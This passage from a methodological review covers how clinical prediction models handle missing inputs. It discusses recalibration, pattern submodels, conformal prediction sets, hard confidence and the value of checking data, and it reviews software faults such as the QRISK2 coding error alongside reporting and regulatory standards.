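With 58 cases among 500 untested patients, the 95% confidence interval for their risk runs from about 9% to 15%. With 6 cases among 50 patients, it runs from 5.5% to 24%, so the clinic couldn't tell whether their risk is above or below its 20% threshold for a scan. With 20 patients, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that none has the disease. The best-fitting constant is then minus infinity, and the model gives every later patient with that pattern a risk of zero.

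*Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* gives a minimum sample of 1,619 patients for recalibrating one model, RISC-Malawi. That calculation accounts for all the weights in the original model, and adjusting only a single constant takes fewer patients. But a hospital needs enough patients with each pattern of missing inputs it wants to correct for.

*On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels in prediction* reports simulations in which models could be harder to fit when fewer patients had missing inputs. There were three inputs, two of which could be missing, and missingness depended strongly on the outcome. With 1,000 patients, about 10% of whom lacked at least one input, the full set of pattern submodels failed to fit in over 90% of the datasets. Small groups caused these failures. In one scenario, about 40 patients lacked only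 the second input, and on average just one of them had the outcome. When about half the patients lacked an input, the submodels failed in 15% to 27% of the datasets. A model with missing indicators, which has fewer weights to fit, never failed when about half the patients lacked an input, but failed in about half the datasets when only 10% did.

When the indicator model fitted reliably in the same simulations, its Brier score and AUC were better than those of the true risks that had generated the data. The paper treats this as a sign of bias, because the predictions were far from those true risks. But the true risks were probabilities given the complete inputs, without the missingness pattern, which carried a lot of information about the outcome. The model's predictions were closer to the missingness-conditional probability. Recalibrating by missingness pattern aims for that same probability,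 so a hospital that does it gets the same improvement and runs the same risk if testing habits change.

Corrections for rare patterns of missing inputs would be less erratic if the model builder pulled them toward a common value. According to the paper, however, this assumes that the patterns need similar corrections, while separate submodels are appealing because they need no assumption about the missing inputs.

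### A shared predictor with penalised corrections

*Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a method for patients who lack whole types of data, such as clinical notes or X-rays. For each pattern of missing data, MOSAIC adds a penalised correction to a predictor fitted on all patients. When a pattern is rare, much of the correction comes from other patients' data.

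MOSAIC first converts each type of data into two lists of numbers. One list is meant to capture what all the types reveal about the patient, and the other what only that type reveals. MOSAIC uses patients who have two types of data to align the common lists. This stage doesn't use outcomes. To predict for patients who have only structured data, such as diagnosis codes, MOSAIC then fits a predictor to all patients, using just the numbers that structured data can supply. Patients who have notes but no structured data still contribute through the common list. Finally, MOSAIC fits a correction to the outcomes of patients who have only structured data, with a penalty on the correction's size.

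For a linear version of the method, Yu and colleagues prove that the correction stage adds a squared error of roughly

min{ (d + ln n) / n_k , size of the true correction squared }

where d is the number of inputs to the predictor, n is the number of patients and n_k is the number with the pattern. A pattern that needs almost no correction costs almost nothing, however rare it is. If it needs a large one, the error depends on how many patients have that pattern, much as it would for a separate submodel. The proof assumes that values are missing completely at random.

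The clinical test used MIMIC, the public hospital database, to predict death at a patient's latest visit from the codes, notes and chest X-rays of earlier visits. Yu and colleagues report 130,873 patients with at least two intensive care visits. These visits may be hospital admissions of any kind. They can't be intensive care stays, because *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports only 94,458 adult stays in the latest version of MIMIC it used.

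MOSAIC outperformed separate pattern submodels and six neural networks on AUC (0.861) and on two measures of how well a model picks out the few patients who die, the area under the precision–recall curve (0.238) and the F1 score (0.326). Yu and colleagues show the other models' scores only in a chart. MOSAIC's lead was generally largest for patients with structured data alone and smallest for those with codes and notes. These measures don't show, for any pattern, whether 10% of the patients given a 10% risk died.

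In their simulations, Yu and colleagues also compared MOSAIC with the shared pattern submodels of Stempfle and colleagues, using the same converted data. The shared submodels did better when the lists specific to each data type were uncorrelated or weakly correlated (0.3), and MOSAIC did better at a correlation of 0.6. Even at 0.6, MOSAIC's correction stage reduced the error only with about 2,000 patients or more.

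### Prediction sets for patients with and without a test

Software can also report a prediction set, a list of possible outcomes built to contain the true one for, say, 90% of patients. In conformal prediction, a common way to build these sets, developers take patients with known outcomes and score each by one minus the probability the model assigned to the true outcome. They set a threshold that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. A new patient's set includes every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold, so it may contain "dies", "survives", both or neither.

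The 90% coverage is an average over all patients. When missing test results are filled in with zero and the selective clinic uses one threshold for everyone, the sets contain the true outcome for 97.6% of tested patients but only 88.4% of untested ones, all of whom get the set "no disease". If the clinic sets a separate threshold for untested patients, their sets contain both outcomes, because 11.6% of them have the disease and "no disease" alone would miss more than the 10% allowed.

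You and colleagues tested separate thresholds on predictions of death in hospital from first-day intensive care data. They used 106,488 records from 82 hospitals in eICU, a public US database, and 58,879 patients from six care units of the single hospital in MIMIC-IV. They divided patients by whether one measurement was on record, choosing the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals or units. They split the eICU hospitals in ten ways, and this measurement was urine output in five splits and bicarbonate in the other five. They chose it using hospitals that they didn't use to train the model, set the thresholds or test the sets.

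The table gives the worst-group gap in percentage points. This is how far coverage (the share of sets containing the true outcome) was from 90% in whichever of the two groups was further off.

| Data | Model | One threshold | By whether the measurement is recorded | By predicted risk, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| eICU | XGBoost | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
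| eICU | Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MIMIC-IV | Logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | XGBoost | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | Neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Grouping by the measurement reduced the gap in all six cases, by a median of 1.9 points. For XGBoost in eICU, the improvement could be due to chance, and the two methods produced different sets for only about 1% of patients.

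Grouping patients by predicted risk did better still in five of the six cases, even though the evaluation compared patients with and without the chosen measurement. It did better in all six when You and colleagues evaluated a broader panel of groups, defined by the presence or absence of each of dozens of measurements. For XGBoost in eICU, the worst gap on the panel was 2.0 points when grouping by risk and 11.6 when grouping by the single measurement. Using only two risk groups also beat using the two measurement groups on the panel, so the number of thresholds doesn't explain the advantage. Risk groups probably did better because a model's errors depend more on the predicted risk than on whether one particular test was recorded. The better coverage came with larger sets, and thresholds based on risk don't guarantee 90% coverage for patients without a given test, even when the new patients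 resemble the old ones.

### Why the gain shrank within hospitals

These gaps are for patients pooled across all the test hospitals. When You and colleagues analyzed each eICU hospital separately, the benefit of grouping by the measurement shrank for logistic regression, almost vanished for the neural network and became a slight loss for XGBoost. The table shows the change in the gap, in percentage points, for the same hospitals throughout. Negative numbers mean an improvement over using a single threshold.

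| Model | Patients pooled | Same hospital weights for both groups | Each hospital's own gap, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.1 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| XGBoost | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Neural network | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

For logistic regression and the neural network, most of the loss occurs in the last step, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. You et al. give an artificial example with two hospitals. In one, the prediction sets contain the true outcome for 80% of patients with a measurement and 100% of those without it. In the other, the figures are reversed. Pooled coverage is exactly 90% in both groups, but at each hospital it is off by 10 points in each group.

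For XGBoost, the sign changes when both groups use the same hospital weights. Pooling weights a hospital that seldom records urine output heavily in the result for patients without it and lightly in the result for patients with it. If the errors at such hospitals differ from those elsewhere, the pooled figure can improve while results at the typical hospital get worse. But the XGBoost reversal may be noise, since its confidence interval includes zero. Some hospitals also had fewer than 40 test patients in a group. With so few patients, chance alone moves coverage by several points, which can hide a real gain.

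Small groups also make the thresholds less reliable. With 1,000 calibration patients in a group, actual coverage typically varies by about 1 percentage point around the target, and with 50 it varies by about 4. A larger sample doesn't help if the group's errors are different at a new hospital.

The most worrying result for a doctor is that the sets rarely included death for patients who died. For XGBoost in eICU with thresholds grouped by the measurement, sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method can come close to 90% overall while missing nearly every death. You et al. raised the 16.1% to 90.8% by setting thresholds for each outcome within each risk group. However, the sets then contained both "dies" and "survives" for 63.7% of patients, which guarantees that the true outcome is included but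 gives staff little to act on.

### Would the missing value change the answer?

When a prediction is too uncertain to act on, staff can often obtain the missing value. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the value is to change what they do. *Missing Value Uncertainty* (Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) defines a prediction's hard confidence as the probability that it would stay the same if the missing values were filled in, and its soft confidence as the probability that the predicted class is correct. If a patient's only missing input is eye colour, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, the prediction has a hard confidence of 100%, however uncertain the diagnosis is.

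At the clinic, a patient whose sample was lost by accident has a 25.3% risk and should have a scan. But 70% of such patients would test negative and not need one, so the hard confidence in the decision to scan is only 30%, and repeating the test makes sense. An untested patient who looks well has an 11.6% risk and shouldn't have a scan. Only 10% of such patients would test positive, so the hard confidence in that decision is 90%.

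Hard confidence can be estimated by drawing many plausible values for the missing inputs, running the model on each and counting how often the answer stays the same. This is slow for images, where each draw means generating part of a picture, so Burnett and colleagues train a second network instead. They first train an ordinary classifier on complete data and freeze it. The second network receives the same examples with parts hidden and learns to output a distribution over the probabilities that the frozen classifier would give for the complete input. They use the Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for describing uncertain probabilities. Hard confidence is the share of this distribution in which the same class is most likely.

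To check the estimates, they hide values, record the hard confidence, and reveal the values. Among predictions with a hard confidence of 80%, about 80% should stay the same. Their missing value calibration error is the average difference between the hard confidence and the share of predictions that stay the same, weighted by the number of predictions at each level of confidence. If the error is large, they multiply the strengths of all the Dirichlet distributions by one number, chosen to minimise the error on validation data. This makes the distributions narrower or wider without changing their averages.

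The method was tested on images, not patients. One test hid the top or bottom half of photographs of faces. For predicting blond hair, the calibration error after adjustment was 0.006, about the same as with 30 generated completions per photograph, and the method took about one second instead of an hour and a half. For predicting a smile, its error was much higher than with the generated completions (0.070 against 0.014). It was also less accurate when half the face was missing (77% against 86%).

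The second network has to learn from complete records, which limits its use in hospitals. If the selective clinic trained it on tested patients, half of whom are positive, it would estimate that an untested patient has a 50% chance of testing positive, when the true figure is 10%. Staff would then order many unnecessary tests. Burnett and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a network on game maps with parts hidden under one rule and tested it on maps that followed the opposite rule. Its calibration error was 0.136, compared with 0.053 for a network trained on the same rule used in the test.

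Hard confidence also treats a change from 19% to 21% the same as a change from 19% to 73% if both cross the threshold, and a biopsy the same as a blood pressure reading. In an appendix, Burnett and colleagues outline a version that weights some wrong decisions more heavily than others. The method also uses the model's answer on complete data as its reference, so a model that is reliably wrong can have a high hard confidence.

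### Choosing what to check when gaps are hidden

Estimating hard confidence requires knowing which values are missing. Many diagnosis records don't show this, like the vaccination records in the theory section, because a 0 can mean either that the patient doesn't have the condition or that nobody recorded it. In *Collecting data when missingness is unknown*, Wu, Dahlem and colleagues (2023) ask which of these zeros a hospital or insurer should pay to check, for example with a laboratory test, home visit or chart review, assuming a fixed model and a limited budget.

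The value of a check depends on three things: whether it would turn the 0 into a 1, how much that would change the prediction, and how much the change would reduce the model's error. Only the change in the prediction is known before the check, so Wu and colleagues rank checks by its size. That size can depend on which other unchecked zeros are really 1s. Suppose a model gives a patient a logit of −3, and each of two unconfirmed diagnoses would add 2. Finding the first would raise the risk from 5% to 27%, or 22 points, and finding the second as well would raise it from 27% to 73%, or 46 points. The method averages over the orders in which the diagnoses could be found, which gives 34 points for each. This average is a Shapley value, as in the SHAP explanations described earlier, except that confirmed inputs stay fixed. A standard optimisation routine then picks the set of checks with the highest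 total Shapley value that fits the budget.

Wu and colleagues tested the ranking on emergency department records in MIMIC-IV, with 39 inputs converted to yes or no. Because nobody knows which real zeros are wrong, they took 500 patients with many recorded conditions and changed some of the 1s to 0s. They then restored values in the order that each method recommended and tracked the AUC. Averaged over the whole process, this ranking improved the AUC 74% to 91% more than random order did, depending on the outcome. Ranking by the effect of changing one input at a time improved it 48% to 60% more than random order.

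The ranking assumes that every unconfirmed zero hides a real condition. It would put a diagnosis that adds 40 points to the risk, but is present in only 1 in 100 patients with an unconfirmed zero, above one that adds 10 points and is present in 30 in 100. Multiplying each increase by the chance that the patient has the condition gives 0.4 and 3 points, which reverses the order. Wu and colleagues suggest this adjustment for hospitals that can estimate how often each condition goes unrecorded. In their test, each input was missing at least half the time, which makes the ranking's assumption less harmful than it would be in well-kept records.

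A newly collected value may also indicate a different risk than the same value did in the training data. In the selective clinic, the model gives anyone with a positive test a 73.1% risk, an estimate based on patients who looked ill. The theory section showed that the same records are compatible with a risk of only 32.1% for patients who look well and would test positive. If the clinic starts testing those patients, it should record who they are and follow them up, because their positive results may need a separate correction too.

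## Clinical practice: surveys, deployed tools, faults and rules

A hospital that wants to correct for missing inputs must know how its software handles them, and this is often unclear for published models. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models*, followed 23 models from development to use, all recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. How the researchers had handled missing data was not reported in 52% of the development articles and 48% of the validation articles. At deployment, 57% of the models required every input and 43% allowed missing values. Only three models handled missing data consistently throughout.

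Inconsistency doesn't always make a model's predictions wrong. In the same group's later simulations, some mismatches did little damage and others worsened calibration. A hospital can't tell which kind it has if the article doesn't describe the method.

Newer reviews found similar problems. Nijman, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2022) found in *Missing data is poorly handled and reported in prediction model studies* that machine-learning researchers most often left out patients with missing data, which methodologists generally advise against. *Risk prediction models for sarcopenia in elderly people* covers 70 models for age-related muscle loss. The developers of 29 models reported no method for handling missing data, those of 30 excluded incomplete records, and those of only five used multiple imputation.

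### What doctors do with a gap

Stempfle concludes in her thesis that medical professionals favour models that handle missing values natively, without filling them in. The evidence comes from a survey of French trauma centres, reported in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (Stempfle, James and colleagues, 2024). Of the 214 clinicians invited, 55 responded and 20 answered every question. The survey described an injured patient with one value missing and presented three simple models for predicting haemorrhagic shock, a dangerous failure of circulation caused by blood loss: a points score, a logistic regression and a decision tree.

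The answers don't clearly support the thesis's conclusion. Almost all of the 23 clinicians who answered the question said that knowing the average haemoglobin level didn't affect their decision. One objected that each patient is unique. Yet filling in the average was among the methods clinicians chose most often for points scores and decision trees. So were surrogate splits, in which a tree uses a different input when the usual one is missing. Some clinicians also chose surrogate splits for the points score and the logistic regression, which have no splits. In their written comments, many preferred to estimate the missing value themselves from the rest of the patient's condition.

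The clinicians more consistently distrusted imputation they couldn't understand. They chose methods such as multiple imputation less than 10% of the time. One clinician explained that the doctor is legally responsible for the decision and so must be able to justify it. Another wanted the software to mark any imputed value and show how uncertain it was, so doctors could compare predictions with and without it.

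These preferences don't show which method is safest. When the software had filled in zero, most respondents said they would ignore that input in the points score. This adds no points, which is the same as assuming the value is normal. If low haemoglobin adds points, a doctor who skips it will underestimate the risk for any patient whose haemoglobin is low. Some respondents instead assumed the worst when a value was missing, which avoids that error but sends more patients for treatment they don't need.

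The researchers imputed the unanswered survey questions, then sorted respondents into four groups by their attitudes to AI and missing data. They suggest that the largest group, with 20 people, might be excluded because its members left so many questions blank.

### Estimating missing inputs during surgery

The Utrecht model for nausea and vomiting after surgery, introduced in the first section, has estimated missing inputs in real use. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2012) describes how a model from Amsterdam was updated with data on 1,847 local patients and tested on another 3,822. In the test group, history of nausea after surgery was missing for 30% of patients, history of motion sickness for 29%, type of operation for 7% and smoking status for 4%.

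The patient's age and sex, and whether they were going home the same day, were always recorded. The software uses these and the surgeon's specialty to estimate the chance that the operation is a high-risk type, such as abdominal surgery. If the specialty is missing too, the software infers it from the operating room, which works because most specialties use only one or two rooms. It then uses the estimated chance of a high-risk operation to help fill in missing values for smoking and past sickness.

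For a 50-year-old woman who is staying overnight, doesn't smoke, has no history of sickness and receives an inhaled anaesthetic, the model predicts a 50% risk for an ordinary operation and 61% for a high-risk one. About 15% of operations are high-risk, so filling in the average when the type of operation is missing gives 51%, whoever the surgeon is. If the software uses the surgeon's specialty, the estimate can move toward 61% for a gynaecologist, who often performs abdominal surgery, and stay at about 50% for an eye surgeon, who never does.

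To test the method, the researchers replaced the operation type, smoking status and history with estimates for every patient whose outcome they knew. The AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.65 when they filled in averages or zeros instead, and 0.68 for the model in the main test. In practice the gain over averages would probably be smaller, because few patients lack all three inputs.

The more elaborate imputation didn't improve average calibration. The calibration intercept was 0.54 with either method, so patients with a predicted risk of 35% had an actual risk of about 48%. Missing inputs probably explain little of this error, because the intercept was already 0.34 in the main test and nausea was more common in the test group (47%) than in the group used to update the model (35%).

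The hospital then ran two studies of the tool in live use, which Kappen and colleagues compared in their 2018 paper. One was a randomised trial with 79 anaesthetists and more than 12,000 patients. Doctors in the intervention group saw each patient's predicted risk on a screen throughout the operation, while the others worked as usual. Those who saw the risk gave more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea.

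In the other study, the hospital added a treatment recommendation to the predicted risk and compared patients before and after the change. This time doctors gave more preventive treatment, especially to high-risk patients, and nausea fell. Other changes over the same period could have contributed. Of the 42 doctors involved, 34 had also taken part in the randomised trial and had received its results.

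Few tools that fill in missing inputs have been tested in this way for their effect on patient outcomes. Both studies compared the whole tool with ordinary care, rather than comparing ways of handling missing inputs, so they can't show whether imputation helped any patient. They also show that a better probability may make no difference unless doctors know how to act on it.

### Cardiovascular risk with inputs hidden

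*Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that a hospital could build into its records system without storing other patients' data. The software keeps only the average of each input and a table of how the inputs vary together. It uses these to calculate the expected value of each missing input, given the patient's known inputs. This is a form of regression imputation, like the corrected weights that Sun and colleagues proposed for the heart failure model.

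The researchers tested the method on records from a cardiovascular study in Utrecht and did not use it in patient care, despite the paper's title. They hid values in the records of 12,616 people, then predicted heart disease with a model based on the Framingham score. In one test they hid total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and use of blood pressure drugs. They measured the average squared difference between patients' risk scores with the filled-in values and their scores with the real values.

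When missing inputs were filled in with averages, the error was 0.130. Estimating them from the model's other inputs reduced the error only slightly, to 0.126, while adding patient data that the model doesn't use reduced it to 0.101. The extra data also raised an AUC-like measure of ranking from 0.68 to 0.70, almost as high as with complete inputs.

Local data mattered even more. When the researchers took the averages and correlations from a different group of 3,880 Utrecht patients, the error rose to 0.193 for averages and 0.159 for the best version of their method. Even that version, when it used the Utrecht data, did worse than plain averages from local patients. Adding some local patients to the Utrecht data reduced the error.

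These tests share the main weakness of other masking experiments, which is that the researchers decided what to hide. Some of the "real" values were also estimates, because 16% of patients in the main group had gaps that the researchers filled in before they started.

### When software loses a recorded value

A value is usually missing because nobody measured or recorded it, but software can also fail to read a value that is in the record. General-practice systems store diagnoses and drugs as codes, and a risk calculator needs a list of the codes that count toward each input. If the list leaves out a code for diabetes, the calculator treats patients with that code as not diabetic, and if the list includes a wrong code, it may count patients without diabetes as diabetic.

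In April 2016 TPP, the company that makes the SystmOne record system, found errors of this kind in its calculator for QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), said the calculator may have overestimated some patients' risk and underestimated others'. NHS England warned practices in a letter, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, that scores calculated since 2009 might be wrong. The fault affected scores that the software calculated from the record, but doctors who cleared the form and typed in the information themselves got correct scores.

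The MHRA heard about the fault on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the MHRA then had the calculator switched off. TPP had fixed the calculator by 9 June. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the largest estimate of how many people had received wrong scores.

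The MHRA judged the overall risk to patients low, and NHS England described the average change in scores as relatively small in its letter. The main danger was to patients near a treatment threshold. NICE recommended considering statins at a ten-year risk of 10%, down from 20% before 2014. In the letter, NHS England estimated that an average practice might have to review up to about 100 patients, and gave priority to people not on statins whose score had risen past 20%.

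Recalculating the scores couldn't fully undo the mistake. The new scores used current data, so a higher score might only mean that the patient had grown older. Patients already on statins were harder to reassess because the drugs had lowered their cholesterol, so a new score below 10% didn't show whether they would have been at low risk without treatment. The letter suggested explaining this to them and letting them choose whether to stay on statins or try stopping.

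### Silent faults and noisy ones

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The faults affected reminders triggered by simple rules, not prediction models, but the rules depended on the same kinds of coded data. The researchers used the number of reminders before and after each fault to estimate how many should have appeared during it. One patient can trigger the same reminder many times, so the table doesn't show how many patients were affected.

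| Reminder | What went wrong | How long | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | Over 3 years | 9,774 missing | It failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added blank conditions on sex and smoking, which no child could meet | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers plotted reminder counts |
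| All reminders | A software upgrade changed how the rules ran | A few days | 859,182 extra | Users complained |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | After a restart, another system reported that no drug was of this type | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users complained |

In both the amiodarone and the clot-prevention faults, the software stopped recognising a drug. The amiodarone reminder appeared only for patients taking the drug, so it gradually disappeared, and nobody noticed for more than three years. The clot-prevention reminder was meant for patients with heart disease who were not taking the drug, so it began to appear for everyone with heart disease, and doctors soon reported it.

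The amiodarone fault was especially hard to see. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, and the reminder applied only after a year of treatment. The number of reminders therefore stayed the same for the first year, then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

The same fault would be even harder to notice in a prediction model, because the model would still produce a plausible probability for every patient. That may be why the QRISK2 errors lasted for up to seven years.

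Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites, and routine system testing at nine. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their checks would catch every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, and those who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

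Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns of faults across different organisations and record systems, including faults caused by changes to codes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which software misjudged how a patient was taking a drug. Some of these errors produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

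The missing-data methods in earlier sections don't fix coding faults. Imputation fills in blank fields, but here the software reads "no diabetes" or "not on amiodarone", so there is no blank to fill. The model can't detect that information is missing, as with the unrecorded vaccinations in the theory section.

Recalibration can make the fault harder to find. If a fault in the selective clinic turned every positive test into a negative one, the model would give all tested patients a 4.7% risk, although 38.9% of them have the disease. Recalibrating on their outcomes would give all of them 38.9%, which is right on average but still does not separate patients at 73.1% from those at 4.7%. Repairing the fault would restore both predictions, because the laboratory still has the results. The clinic would then also have to remove the recalibration, or its predictions would be too high.

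Coding faults also raise the question of who is to blame. *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?*, a legal analysis, separates errors in the software from mistakes doctors make because a screen is badly designed. A doctor has little chance of noticing that a calculator has misread a code, but can spot an empty box on a form.

### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

Reporting guidelines call for researchers to explain how they handled missing inputs but don't prescribe a method. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials of AI tools, includes an item on how researchers assessed and handled unavailable or poor-quality input data. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early studies of AI tools in live use, has a similar item. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 checklist for articles about prediction models, covers both missing data in the study and how users should handle unavailable inputs once the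 model is in use. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality of prediction model studies, including their treatment of missing data.

If researchers followed these guidelines, hospitals would have the information that was missing from about half the articles on NICE-recommended models. But a developer can satisfy the items on missing inputs by stating that the software fills in zero. The items don't require separate calibration results for patients with missing inputs, and a hospital would need those results to detect missing-input bias.

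In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration issued non-binding guidance on this exemption that advised developers to tell doctors about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance and widened the range of software that it leaves unregulated in practice.

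The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Developers of such software will have to provide instructions that describe the required input data where appropriate. Hospitals will have to make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative enough for the software's purpose. Neither requirement covers what the software should do when an input is missing, and neither applied to medical devices yet in late 2026. Both were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

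### Safeguards at the bedside

The simplest safeguard is to mark imputed values on the screen. The French survey shows that some doctors want this, but it didn't test whether marking improves their decisions. The Utrecht trial is a reason for caution because doctors there changed their prescribing when they saw a predicted risk, but their patients were no better off.

Software could also show how much the predicted risk depends on the missing value. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, proposes reporting both the average and the range of the predictions from multiple imputation. *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* tried a related approach with SCORE2, a European heart-risk calculator, on data from 359 women in Bern. The paper presents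 the result as a first indication of risk, not a replacement for a calculation with every input.

For a patient in the clinic whose sample was lost by accident, the screen could show "25%; 5% if the test is negative, 73% if positive". The doctor could then see that repeating the test could change the decision. Staff would need to understand that 5% and 73% are the risks for each test result, not the limits of a margin of error. The 25% also depends on the imputation, and would be too high for patients whom staff chose not to test.

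Another safeguard is to give no prediction when too much is missing. More than half of the NICE-recommended models require every input. In the Bordeaux trauma records, that rule would leave 37.5% of patients without a prediction. It may also tempt staff to enter a guess to make the calculator run, which hides the fact that the value is missing.

Requiring a minimum set of essential inputs makes more sense than limiting how many can be missing. In the tests by Nijman and colleagues, hiding five inputs and filling in averages lowered the ranking measure from about 0.70 to 0.68, but hiding only age and sex lowered it to 0.61. In a study of 419,533 people in the Swedish diabetes register, Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022) found that filling in typical values worked about as well as more complex methods unless age was missing. These results support requiring age for cardiovascular models.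 They don't show which inputs other models should require, or whether refusing to predict when essential inputs are missing leads to better care.

Monitoring has better evidence, at least for finding faults. After discovering the amiodarone problem by chance, Wright and colleagues plotted the daily counts of all 201 active reminders, and the gap in lead-test reminders stood out immediately. They recommend continuously monitoring the software and any outside systems it relies on, and retesting existing rules after every upgrade or change of codes. They didn't test how many faults this would prevent.

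A hospital using a prediction model could track how often each input is missing at each site, because an overall rate can hide a local failure. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size each lack a lactate result for half of their patients, and one stops sending results to the software. Its missing rate rises to 100%, but the overall rate rises only from 50% to 55%.

Missing rates alone wouldn't have revealed the QRISK2 or amiodarone faults, because the software read the lost values as "no". The hospital also has to track how often each condition or drug is recorded as present. If 8% of a practice's patients normally have diabetes, the odds of the calculator finding none among the next 100 by chance are about 1 in 4,000. A gradual fault like the one with amiodarone would take longer to show up. Staff could check for this kind of fault by running a few test patients with known answers through the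 software after every change. The demonstration in Boston exposed the amiodarone fault by using a test patient in this way.
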